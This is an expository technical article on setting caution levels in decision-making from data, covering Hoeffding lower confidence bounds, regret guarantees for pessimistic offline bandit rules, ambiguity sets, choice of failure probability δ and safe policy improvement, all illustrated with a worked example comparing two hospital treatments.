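# Deriving pessimism levels from statistical confidence bounds and ambiguity sets

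## What it means to set caution from data

A pessimism level is the amount by which a decision rule marks an option down because the evidence about it is thin. It can be a penalty subtracted from an estimate, the size of a set of possibilities whose worst member the rule plans for, or the required probability that such a set contains the truth. A hospital comparing an established treatment with a new one could set the level by judgement, try several values and keep the one that seems to work, or compute it from the number of patients observed and a stated chance of being wrong.

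Researchers in several fields have worked out how to do that computation. The usual tool for bandits (choices among options with unknown average rewards) and offline reinforcement learning (learning a policy for sequential decisions from a fixed dataset) is the lower confidence bound. This bound is a number, computed from the data, that lies below the true value with a stated probability. Distributionally robust optimization, which developed mainly in operations research, uses sets of probability distributions, and conformal prediction uses sets of possible outcomes. The notation differs a good deal, but the idea is the same.

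### Options with unequal evidence

The expected value of an option is the average reward it would give over an unlimited number of trials under the same conditions. Regret is the expected value of the best option minus that of the option chosen. Someone who knew every expected value would pick the largest and have no regret, but in practice people have only averages over finite records, some much shorter than others.

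Taking the highest average is the obvious rule, but it can select an option that was only lucky. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem with an example about archers. A selector asks each archer to shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. A poor archer rarely hits the bull's-eye, but if enough poor archers shoot, one of them probably will, and that one goes to the competition.

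Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give a sharper version in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. One option always pays 1/2. Its rivals pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so their expected payoff is 1/4. Nearly all the data come from the steady option, and at least one rival has been tried only once. If that trial paid 1, the rival's observed average is 1, and a rule that picks the highest average chooses it. More data with the same imbalance may not help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 observations or more, there is a problem on which this rule has an expected regret of almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best option accounts for about nine tenths of the data.

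Picking the option with the highest average favours options whose errors happen to be upward. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the names that different communities have for this effect, among them overfitting, optimization bias and the optimizer's curse. The effect is missing from a natural objection to marking down the option with the short record, which is that its average may be too low just as easily as too high. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, raise this objection against their own method. It is roughly right for one option fixed in advance, since Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that in large samples the average overstates the true value about half the time.

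### A penalty with a probability attached

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty b from each option's average and pick the option with the highest result. The penalty shrinks as the option's number of trials n grows. The size of b strongly affects the choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that as the multiplier on b grows without limit, the rule ends up choosing whichever option has the most trials. The rule goes back to choosing the highest average as the multiplier falls to zero.

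Many methods let the user choose the multiplier. Maurer and Pontil's learning rule penalises each candidate by λ√(V/n), where V is the variance of its results in the sample and λ is a free parameter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a common practice of adding a term that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. The user must set the weight on that term too. A hand-set weight may work well, but the user cannot tell from it how often the penalised estimate will lie below the true value.

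Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, supplies that missing probability. Take n independent rewards, each between 0 and 1, with expected value μ. The probability that their average exceeds μ by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). The proof, which Seldin sets out in full, is short:

1. Multiply the total deviation from the mean by a positive number t and exponentiate. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so it is enough to bound the mean of this exponential.
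2. Because the rewards are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of n separate means. Each of them is at most e^(t²/8), since the rewards stay within a range of length 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε). Setting t = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²).

The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The sample average minus ε is a lower confidence bound, meaning it lies below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. Quadrupling the number of trials halves the penalty ε. Reducing δ increases the penalty only slowly, because δ enters through a logarithm. Seldin stresses that the probability applies to the sample average and not to μ. If the data collection were repeated many times, at most a fraction δ of the bounds would be too high, but the bound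 from any particular dataset is either true or false.

A comparison of k options needs all k bounds to be true together. Here the union bound helps: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Giving each option a failure probability of δ/k keeps the total at δ, whether or not the errors of different options are related. The penalty becomes

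b = √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)).

Maurer and Pontil state this form for a finite set of candidates. Rashidinejad and colleagues use 2k instead of k because they bound errors in both directions. The number of options is also inside the logarithm, so with δ = 0.05, going from 2 options to 2,000 raises the penalty by about 70 percent.

Suppose option A averages 0.70 over 400 trials and option B averages 0.80 over 40. With k = 2 and δ = 0.05, ln(k/δ) is 3.69.

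| Option | Average | Trials | Penalty b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 400 | 0.068 | 0.632 |
| B | 0.80 | 40 | 0.215 | 0.585 |

The rule picks A, although B has the higher average. It would have picked B if B had maintained that average over 66 trials. The choice is not very sensitive to δ, which would have to rise to about 0.36 to change it.

A penalty of the same form, c/√n, could instead be set by hand. The rule then picks B with c = 0.5 and A with c = 1, and nothing in the data favours one value of c over the other. The Hoeffding penalty in the table is equivalent to c = 1.36. It still requires judgement, because someone has to choose δ, but people can argue about what δ should be because it is the chance they will accept that one of the bounds is false.

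### The worst case over what the data have not ruled out

A lower confidence bound can also be read as a worst case. The data leave an interval of plausible means for option A, starting at 0.632, and the bound is the smallest mean in it. Written generally, a cautious rule chooses the option a that maximises

min over z in Z of value(a, z),

where Z is the set of possibilities that the data have not ruled out. The three families differ in what z stands for.

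With lower confidence bounds, z is an unknown mean, or a set of parameters that determines the means. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, study problems where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation and the action, with unknown weights. Any confidence set for the weights gives a cautious value for a policy, which is its lowest expected reward over the weights in the set. For the sets they use, this minimum has a closed form, an estimate minus a penalty, and the ordinary lower-bound rule is a special case. Jiang and Xie describe the same construction for offline reinforcement learning, which keeps every value function that fits the data to within a tolerance and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them.

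In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), z is a probability distribution and Z is an ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues define the problem as finding the decision with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. With rewards, the aim is to find the decision with the largest expected reward under the worst distribution. This matches the worked example exactly if each trial either succeeds or fails. Option A then has 280 successes in 400 trials, and a distribution is just a success probability. If the ambiguity set contains every success probability within 0.068 of 0.70, the worst is 0.632, the same number as before. When trials can have many different results, a distribution can differ from the observed frequencies in more ways, and the radius (the greatest distance from those frequencies that the set allows) has to be derived separately.

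In conformal prediction, z is a single outcome. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who must act before seeing the outcome, such as a doctor choosing a treatment while the diagnosis is uncertain. The prediction set lists possible diagnoses and contains the real one with probability at least 1 − α, where α corresponds to δ. The doctor picks the treatment whose worst result over the listed diagnoses is best. With probability at least 1 − α, the actual result is no worse than that worst result.

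This last kind of worst case is much harsher on options A and B. A failed on 30 percent of its trials and B on 20 percent, so a set meant to contain the next result with 95 percent probability has to include failure for both. The worst outcome is then 0 for both, and the rule cannot rank them. More trials would not help unless they showed a much lower failure rate, because more data reduce uncertainty about the average but not the variability of individual results. A prediction set therefore suits decisions where a single result matters, while a bound on the mean suits a choice repeated many times.

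### Three questions about any bound

All these guarantees rely on the fact that if the truth is in Z, the true value of the chosen option cannot be lower than its worst case over Z. For ambiguity sets, Simeone uses this to give a short proof that when the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen action's true value falls below its worst-case value with probability at most δ. For any method, it remains to ask whether the bound holds as often as claimed, whether it applies to the chosen option in actual use, and whether maximising it leads to good decisions.

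The claimed frequency depends on assumptions that a user can easily break. Hoeffding's inequality needs rewards within a known range, independent trials, and a number of trials that did not depend on the results. Seldin notes that the average of dependent observations may never approach the expected value. In an extreme case, where a faulty logger copies one result 400 times, the average is 0 or 1, but the formula still gives a penalty of 0.068.

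A bound can also hold more often than intended, which is safe but marks options down more than necessary. The worked example allowed a 2.5 percent chance that the average would overshoot by 0.068. For 400 independent success-or-failure trials, a normal approximation puts that chance at no more than about 0.3 percent, whatever the true success rate. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the rewards, so its penalty is the same for a steady option as for an erratic one. This drawback led Maurer and Pontil to bounds based on the observed variance.

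A bound that holds for one option named in advance may fail for an option chosen because it performed best in the data. The union bound fixes this for a fixed list of k options, because all k bounds hold together and the chosen option is one of them. It does not correct for a change in conditions. If A's 400 trials took place on last year's patients and this year's are sicker, 0.632 is a bound on a quantity that no longer matters. It may also be the wrong quantity for a user who cares about how bad the failures are. Simeone observes that a guarantee about the frequency of failure carries no information about severity. Such a user would instead look at the average result over the worst share α of cases.

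A lower bound can be valid and still lead to a poor choice. Zero, for example, is a valid lower bound for every option whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it doesn't help choose among them. Even informative bounds can mislead. In the worked example, with a uniform prior on each success rate, B is about 90 percent likely to be the better option given the data, but the rule still picks A.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also favour B. With upper bounds that use the same penalties, A lies between 0.632 and 0.768 and B between 0.585 and 1, with a total failure probability of at most 0.10. Choosing A risks a regret of up to 0.368, if A is at its lowest and B at its highest, while choosing B risks at most 0.183. Jiang and Xie describe a similar case in which two options have the same worst-case regret and choosing between them at random halves it, while the lower-bound rule settles on one.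 Securing a high minimum and avoiding a large regret are different aims. Some theorems limit the regret of lower-bound rules, but they are reassuring only when the best option has a fairly long record, and if B is the best option, its record is just 40 trials.

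## Choosing among options by their lower confidence bounds

If we pick the option with the highest lower confidence bound on a fixed dataset, our regret is at most twice the penalty on the best option, as long as all the intervals hold. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore because they could not find the paper that first stated it.

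### Twice the penalty on the best option

Let m(a) be the average reward of option a in the data, μ(a) its expected value, and b(a) its penalty. Suppose that every μ(a) lies within b(a) of m(a). Let a* be the best option and c the option with the highest lower bound.

1. The interval for a* holds, so μ(a*) ≤ m(a*) + b(a*).
2. The right-hand side equals [m(a*) − b(a*)] + 2b(a*), which is the lower bound of a* plus twice its penalty.
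3. No option has a higher lower bound than c, so μ(a*) ≤ [m(c) − b(c)] + 2b(a*).
4. The interval for c holds, so m(c) − b(c) ≤ μ(c). Therefore μ(a*) − μ(c) ≤ 2b(a*).

The proof requires the lower bound for every option, since any option could turn out to be c, but the upper bound only for a*. That makes k + 1 one-sided bounds for k options. In the example of option A (average 0.70 over 400 trials) and option B (0.80 over 40), each of the three bounds fails with probability at most 0.025, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.925. Under the guarantee, regret is at most 0.136 if A is the better option and at most 0.43 if B is, but the user does not know which limit applies.

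The result does not depend on the chosen option's penalty, which is why bad options with short records do little harm. While the intervals hold, luck cannot have inflated an option's average by more than its penalty, so its lower bound is no higher than its expected value. A bad option can therefore be chosen over a* only if its expected value is at least as high as the lower bound of a*, and choosing it then loses little.

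The same steps work for other scores. In the table, c stands for whichever option the rule in question picks.

| Score | Regret is at most | The bound is small if |
|---|---|---|
| Average minus penalty | 2b(a*) | the best option has a long record |
| Average | b(a*) + b(c) | the best and the chosen option both have long records |
| Average plus penalty | 2b(c) | the chosen option has a long record |

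Nobody knows in advance which option will win, so a guarantee for the second or third rule has to allow for the largest penalty on any option. (The third rule makes more sense where the user can go on trying options, because a mistaken choice then at least lengthens the record of the option chosen.)

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace the difference to an asymmetry between underestimating and overestimating an option's value. For any score used in place of the true value, they bound the regret by the sum of two terms. The first is the smallest total, over all options, of an option's shortfall from the best and the amount by which the score underestimates that option. The second is the largest overestimate of any option. A single good option with an accurate score makes the first term small, but the second is small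 only if the score doesn't overestimate any option by much.

One published example has 1,000 options. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99 and has been tried 10,000 times. Each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.01 and has been tried once. Almost certainly, at least one of those 999 single trials paid 1 and the first option failed at least once, so the option with the highest average has an expected payoff of only 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding penalty is about 0.022 for the first option and 2.2 for each of the others. The options whose single trial paid 1 therefore have a lower bound of about −1.2, while the first option has one of about 0.97 and is chosen.

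The penalty needs to differ between options. Subtracting one large constant from every score would also remove the overestimates, but Buckman and colleagues point out that this would increase the underestimates by the same amount and leave the choice unchanged. They also consider subtracting only a fraction of the penalty, and remark that the best fraction is generally between zero and one. Their bound cannot help find that fraction, because no fraction gives a smaller bound than the whole penalty does.

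The guarantee does not require a long record for the best option. Jiang and Xie note that any other option i with a good expected value and a narrow interval can replace a* in the argument, and the regret is then at most μ(a*) − μ(i) + 2b(i). If some option is 0.05 worse than the best and has a penalty of 0.02, the regret is at most 0.09, even if nobody ever tried the best option.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the same argument from average reward to measures of risk. The method estimates the whole distribution of rewards under each policy and bounds the error of that estimate. The penalty is this error bound times a constant that reflects how sensitive the risk measure is to such errors. The regret again depends only on the error bound for the best policy.

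### How rarely the data contain the best option

To turn 2b(a*) into a rate, Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that each of the N observations comes from an option drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Their coefficient C* is 1 divided by the probability of drawing the best option. It equals 1 if all the data come from the best option, 2 if half of them do, and 20 if one observation in twenty does. The best option then has about N/C* trials, and with high probability at least half that many. Putting N/(2C*) into the Hoeffding penalty gives

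regret ≤ 2√(C* ln(2k/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided that N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ). For 10 options, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 when C* is 2 and 0.22 when C* is 20. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same rate for normally distributed rewards, with a leading constant of 4. They emphasise that the rule adapts to C* without anyone having to know it. That is a real convenience, though a user who does not know C* cannot work out the bound either. The dataset shows how many trials each option has, but it does not show which option is best.

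Picking the option with the highest average has no comparable guarantee, even when C* is close to 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this rule's expected regret stays at almost 0.3 on a problem where C* is only 1.1. There, the best option always gives a reward of, say, 2/3, while each rival gives 0.7 half of the time and nothing otherwise. There are N³ options, so almost every rival that appears in the data appears just once. For N = 500, the chance that none of these rivals has an average of 0.7 is less than one in a million.

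Chen and colleagues give an example with only two options, which may look less contrived than one with 125 million options for 500 observations. One option has expected value 1 and N − 1 trials, and the other has expected value 0 and a single trial, with normal noise of variance 1 on every reward. However large N is, that single trial exceeds the first option's average often enough to keep the expected regret of choosing the highest average above 0.075, and for large N the regret is about 0.16. The first option, which the data collectors used most, also has the more precise estimate, so the lower-bound rule picks it with high probability. Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that the rule "trusts" the preference of the dataset.

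When C* is 2 or more, no rule can do much better than √(C*/N). Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this with two nearly identical problems. Option 1 has expected value 1/2 in both. Option 2 supplies a share 1/C* of the data and is slightly worse than option 1 in one problem and slightly better in the other. If the difference is about √(C*/N), there are too few trials of option 2 to tell the problems apart, so any rule will choose wrongly fairly often in at least one of them. The lower-bound rule is therefore optimal in this range, apart from a logarithmic factor.

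When C* is below 2, more than half of the data are expected to come from the best option. Picking the option with the most trials, regardless of rewards, then does better than the lower-bound rule. It can fail only if the best option receives no more than half of the trials. For C* = 1.5, the probability of that is at most e^(−0.059N), which is about 0.3 percent for 100 observations and negligible for 1,000. The error bound for the lower-bound rule shrinks only as 1/√N.

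Changing δ does not close the gap. A very large penalty makes the lower-bound rule behave like the most-trials rule, which would suit a C* of 1.5. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that if the penalty is large enough to match the faster rate at that C*, the lower-bound rule no longer achieves its 1/√N rate on a problem with a C* of 6. The most-trials rule fails completely once C* exceeds 2, because a bad option can then have the longest record. Someone who knew whether C* was above or below 2 could pick the right rule, but they can't learn this from the data.

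The difficulty disappears in a slightly harder problem, where the best option depends on an observed situation, such as a patient's age group. With two or more situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that lower bounds are optimal up to logarithmic factors for every value of C*. This is because the trials of bad options may all fall in one rare situation. The most-tried option in that situation is then a bad one, even if nine tenths of the whole dataset consists of good choices.

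### Optimism does as well in the worst case

These results seem to settle the matter in favour of pessimism, at least when C* is 2 or more. Xiao and colleagues dispute that. They fix the number of trials n for each option and give each option the score

average + α/√n.

A negative α gives a lower bound, a positive α an upper bound, and α = 0 the plain average. Let β be the multiplier at which all the intervals hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a suitable δ, every α from −β to β gives a worst-case regret of at most a constant times √(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of trials in the shortest record. They also prove that no rule can have a worst-case regret much below 1/√n_min. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic scores are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has much smaller regret on its own worst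 problem. The theorem also holds when α differs between options.

The table of regret bounds helps explain this. All three entries are at most twice the largest penalty on any option, and the option with the fewest trials has the largest penalty. If that option might be either the best or the worst, no rule can guarantee low regret. For options A and B, the 40 trials of B limit the guarantee any rule can have, and the 400 trials of A hardly help.

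The two papers are compatible because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best option supplies at least a share 1/C* of the data, and this restriction provides most of the case for pessimism. Xiao and colleagues also allow problems in which the best option is the one with the least data.

Rules with the same worst case can perform very differently on a particular problem, and Xiao and colleagues work out when each does well. The lower-bound rule needs one good option with a lot of data. The upper-bound rule needs a lot of data on every option worse than some good option, since a bad option with little data can have a high upper bound. Picking the highest average has a small regret bound only when both conditions hold for the same good option.

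They tested this in simulations with 100 options, with expected values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and normal reward noise of variance 1. In two of the four set-ups, one option supplied 30 percent of the data and the other 99 shared the rest equally. That option was the best in the first set-up and the tenth best in the second. The lower-bound rule had the lowest regret in both, averaged over 500 runs. In the other two set-ups, the data contained plenty of trials of most options but very few of the best option in one, and very few of the ten best in the other. The upper-bound rule had the lowest regret in these two, and choosing the option with the highest average did not give the lowest regret in any of the four.

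Xiao and colleagues use a counting argument to estimate how often the lower-bound rule has a smaller regret bound than the upper-bound rule. Suppose that m of the k options have unlimited data, that the others have one trial each, and that chance alone decides which options are in the first group. The lower-bound rule then has the smaller regret bound unless the well-tested options are exactly the m worst. This exception has probability 1/2 with two options, one of them well tested, and 1/252 with ten options, five of them well tested. Their simulations showed a similar pattern. With two options, each rule was best on half of the problems, and as the number of options grew, the share on which the lower-bound rule was best quickly approached 1.

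This argument is helpful, but it assumes that quality did not influence which options people tested, which is seldom true of real datasets. The case for the lower-bound rule is stronger than the count suggests if people tended to use what worked, and weaker if the good options are recent inventions.

### No rule is best on every problem

Xiao and colleagues prove that, with a fixed dataset, no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every individual problem. Such rules do exist, in the limit of many trials, for bandits in which the learner chooses each trial and aims to keep total regret low.

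Their proof uses two options and two mirror-image problems, with option 1 better in the first and option 2 better by the same amount in the second. A rule biased towards option 1, which picks option 2 only if it is ahead by some margin, beats an unbiased rule on the first problem and loses to it on the second. A rule biased towards option 2 does the opposite. Both biased rules are minimax optimal up to a constant, but no single rule can match each of them on the problem that favours it. Any rule falls short on one of the two problems by a factor that grows exponentially in √n_min.

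The theorem compares ratios of regrets that may both be tiny, so a large ratio may matter little in practice. In the pair of problems behind the proof, the two expected values differ by at least 1/2. With 100 trials in the shorter record, picking the higher average errs less than once in a million. A leaning rule errs far less often on its favourable problem, but the difference is too small to notice when choosing a treatment. The theorem does rule out defending pessimism by showing that it is close to the best possible on every problem.

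To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues then divide each rule's regret on a problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's expected value if one already knew which option was best. This difficulty depends mainly on how many times the best option has been tried. By this measure the lower-bound rule is nearly optimal, since the ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For both of the other rules, there are sequences of datasets on which the ratio exceeds this limit by an ever larger factor.

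The weighting gives little weight to regret on problems where the best option has few trials and a lot where it has many, so it builds in much the same preference as C* does. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a characterisation of pessimism, which helps when the data are informative about the value of the best option.

Jiang and Xie reply differently, arguing that an algorithm should generally be analysed under the measure it uses. By that standard, theorems about regret do not count against the lower-bound rule, whose aim is a high guaranteed minimum.

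### What the choice rests on

Buckman and colleagues argue that bad policies greatly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so untested options are likely to be mostly bad. They also argue that the data provide little information about most policies, good or bad. A policy that looks excellent on thin evidence is then more likely to be a bad policy with lucky results than a good one. If this is true, pessimism sacrifices little performance even when the well-tested options are poor, because a rule that prefers untested options will mostly find other poor ones.

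Their experiments show that the result depends on which policy collected the data. They used four simplified Atari games, which are sequential problems, and set the penalty for departing from the behaviour policy by hand. Learning without a penalty worked well on exploratory data and badly on data from a near-optimal player. The penalised method did well on the near-optimal data and somewhat better than imitation when the data were more exploratory. In Freeway, it barely improved on imitation, although the unpenalised method came close to optimal play on moderately exploratory data. Each result is an average of only three runs.

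So the case for choosing by lower bounds depends on a judgement that the data probably contain plenty of trials of at least one good option. Confidence intervals are not enough to support that judgement, because they describe the options people tried, and the judgement requires comparing those options with the ones people hardly tried.

If every confidence interval contains its option's true value, the regret of the chosen option is at most the highest upper bound among all options minus the chosen option's lower bound. For example, if rewards cannot exceed 1 and the chosen option's lower bound is 0.95, no other option can be better by more than 0.05.

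Choosing option A could still mean a regret of 0.368, so the next step is to ask why the hospital used A ten times as often as B. If doctors could choose freely between the two and moved towards A because their patients did better on it, the imbalance is some evidence for A, and the lower-bound rule makes good use of it. If B only became available in the last month of the records, the imbalance is no evidence about which treatment is better, and the rule favours A because A was available for longer.

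## Choosing the failure probability

The data supply the averages and the numbers of trials, but someone has to choose δ. That requires knowing what δ promises.

### What δ covers

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) applies the same guarantee to learning algorithms in general. If the data were collected repeatedly, the algorithm would return an unacceptable result for at most about a share δ of the datasets. For the hospital, δ = 0.05 therefore applies to the whole procedure of collecting records and computing bounds. It does not mean that option A has a 5 percent chance of being the worse treatment. B may be better even if both bounds hold.

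The failure probability δ does not reflect how severe a failure is. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that is unacceptable if its probability of a false negative exceeds 0.1 percent. Here δ is the chance that the training data produce an unacceptable classifier, whether its false-negative rate is 0.2 percent or 50 percent.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound may be false but is unlikely to be false by much. For A, the chance that the estimate exceeds the true mean reward by 0.068 or more is at most 2.5 percent, and the chance that it does so by 0.097 or more is at most 0.05 percent.

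### Light and heavy tails

| δ | Lower bound of A | Lower bound of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.603 | 0.492 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.632 | 0.585 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.655 | 0.658 | B |

Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises both penalties by only about 44 percent. A still ranks above B at all the usual values of δ, which are far below the switch to B at about δ = 0.36.

This weak, logarithmic dependence on δ requires rewards that are bounded or light-tailed, meaning that extreme rewards are very rare. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that if the user knows only the rewards' standard deviation σ, the best general bound on the error of the average is close to Chebyshev's, σ/√(nδ). Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 then multiplies the penalty by about seven.

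A different estimate, the median of means, restores the logarithm:

1. Split the n trials into equal blocks of m trials and average each block.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average lies within 2σ/√m of the expected value with probability at least 3/4.
3. Take the median of the block averages. It can miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks do.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of that is at most e^(−g/8) for g blocks. Using about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks brings it down to δ, and the error limit becomes σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

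For 400 trials, the penalties in multiples of σ are as follows.

| Estimate and assumption | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, light tails | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Average, only σ known | 0.22 | 1.58 |
| Median of means, only σ known | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The median of means has the smaller guaranteed error only when δ is below about 0.006. Its estimate also depends on δ, which determines the number of blocks. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015) shows that this dependence is unavoidable, because no single estimate achieves the logarithmic rate over a useful range of δ when nothing is known except that the variance is finite. A user who changes δ must therefore recompute the estimate as well as the penalty. If the variance is infinite, more data help less. In one case that Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem covers, the error is proportional to n^(-1/3), so quadrupling the trials cuts it by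 37 percent instead of 50 percent.

None of these formulas helps someone who has to estimate σ from the same records. Consider an option that pays 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 999 in the remaining case. Its expected value is 0, but about two thirds of 400-trial records contain no loss. In those records the average and the median of means are both 1 and the observed variance is zero, so a penalty proportional to the observed spread is zero for every δ. The true σ is about 32, but the user would have to learn that from another source.

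### A failure probability from costs

A lower δ means a larger penalty, and a higher δ means more frequent errors. Xiao and colleagues put both effects into one bound on expected regret by adding δ to the usual limit of twice the penalty on the best option. The added term assumes a loss of at most 1 when the bounds fail. If the loss is at most L, then for rewards between 0 and 1 the total is

√(2 ln(k/δ)/n) + δL,

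where n is the number of trials of the best option. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives

δ = 1/(L√(2n ln(k/δ))),

which is easy to solve by repeated substitution. With L = 1, the answer is 0.016 if A is the best option and 0.060 if B is. If a failure would cost ten times as much, for example because it also brings lawsuits, the answers are 0.0013 and 0.0045. The hospital would choose A at all four levels.

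This is a rough guide, because it minimises an upper bound on regret and needs the record length of the best option, which is unknown. But the total varies fairly little with δ. For 400 trials and L = 1, it is 0.171 at the best δ, 0.186 at δ = 0.05 and 0.196 at δ = 0.001. With heavy tails, preventing failures requires a much larger penalty. If the same calculation uses Chebyshev's penalty, the best δ shrinks only as (L√n)^(−2/3), so a user should accept more frequent failures.

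The calculation also shows why theory papers let δ shrink as the data grow. With δ fixed at 0.05 and L = 1, the bound on expected regret never falls below 0.05, however large the dataset. Xiao and colleagues avoid this in their worst-case theorem by setting δ to √(32 ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the length of the shortest record. For two options, that gives 0.84 with 40 trials, 0.098 with 10,000 and 0.013 with a million. This choice makes the two terms of the bound shrink together, so it would be odd for a hospital to treat 0.84 as a recommended failure probability.

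Applied work usually keeps δ at a round number such as 0.05, which is easy to explain. When records are long, though, a small increase in the penalty allows a much smaller δ. If A had 40,000 trials, its penalty at δ = 0.05 would be 0.007. Raising the penalty to 0.010 would reduce δ to about 0.001.

### Keeping a baseline until the data show an improvement

Some rules use δ differently, keeping a known baseline unless the data show, at level δ, that a new option is better. Suppose A is the hospital's baseline and its expected value is exactly 0.70. If B is the only candidate and δ = 0.05, B's lower bound is 0.606, so the rule keeps A. B would have to maintain its average of 0.80 over 150 trials to replace A, compared with 66 under the ordinary lower-bound rule. At δ = 0.001, the baseline rule would require 346 trials.

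*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies this idea to sequential decisions. The method uses a fifth of the trajectories, which are records of single runs of the task, to find one promising policy and the rest only to test it. This avoids dividing δ over all the policies searched. Since the old policy produced the data, the test multiplies each trajectory's total reward by the ratio of the probability of its actions under the new policy to their probability under the old one. If the lower bound on the average reweighted reward is below the baseline, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays.

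They compare three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality, similar to Hoeffding's, needs no extra assumptions. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data. On artificial data with a heavy upper tail and an allowed error rate of 5 percent, the concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent on small samples and approached 5 percent on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 percent at all sample sizes. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) point out in *Bootstrapping with Models* that a bootstrap bound has an error rate of approximately δ rather than at most δ, because it has no guarantee for finite samples.

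The bound with the strongest guarantee needs the most data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, the concentration inequality never produced a new policy from 50 trajectories. It could produce improvements from 900, or from 400 when cross-validation guided the search for a candidate policy. A version that repeatedly collected data and used the bootstrap found improvements with as few as 50. The repeated experiments allowed a 5 percent error rate, but Thomas and colleagues found no false approvals in a gridworld or in digital marketing, and a rate below 0.6 percent in Mountain Car.

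Heavy tails probably explain part of this caution. A few trajectories receive very large weights and contribute much of the expected value. Most datasets miss them, so the average tends to be too low. In the earlier example of a rare large loss, missing the extreme case made the average too high. A heavy tail can therefore make a lower bound safer if it is the upper tail, or more dangerous if it is the lower tail.

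Thomas and colleagues (2019) extend the test to any measurable kind of undesirable behaviour. They call algorithms that meet such limits Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. In one experiment, they predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to overpredict men's grades and underpredict women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the two groups' average errors within 0.05, with about 95 percent probability. Another experiment tested rules for insulin doses in a simulator of human metabolism. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the initial rule with one to five months of data.

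An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the guarantee for every δ, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. Datasets on which the old policy stays count as successes, so if a rule proposes a new policy on only 10 percent of datasets, δ = 0.05 allows half of its proposals to be worse than the baseline.

### Falling back only where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid an all-or-nothing test. Their method counts how often each action appears in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. Elsewhere it optimises using a model estimated from the data. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

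(4V/(1 − γ))√(2 ln(2SM·2^S/δ)/N) − (estimated improvement).

Here S is the number of states, M the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward and γ the discount on later rewards. In the first experiment, a grid of 25 squares with four actions, V is 1 and γ is 0.95. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises the term to 137. The theorem is true, but its bound gives no protection at this threshold, and changing δ hardly affects the bound.

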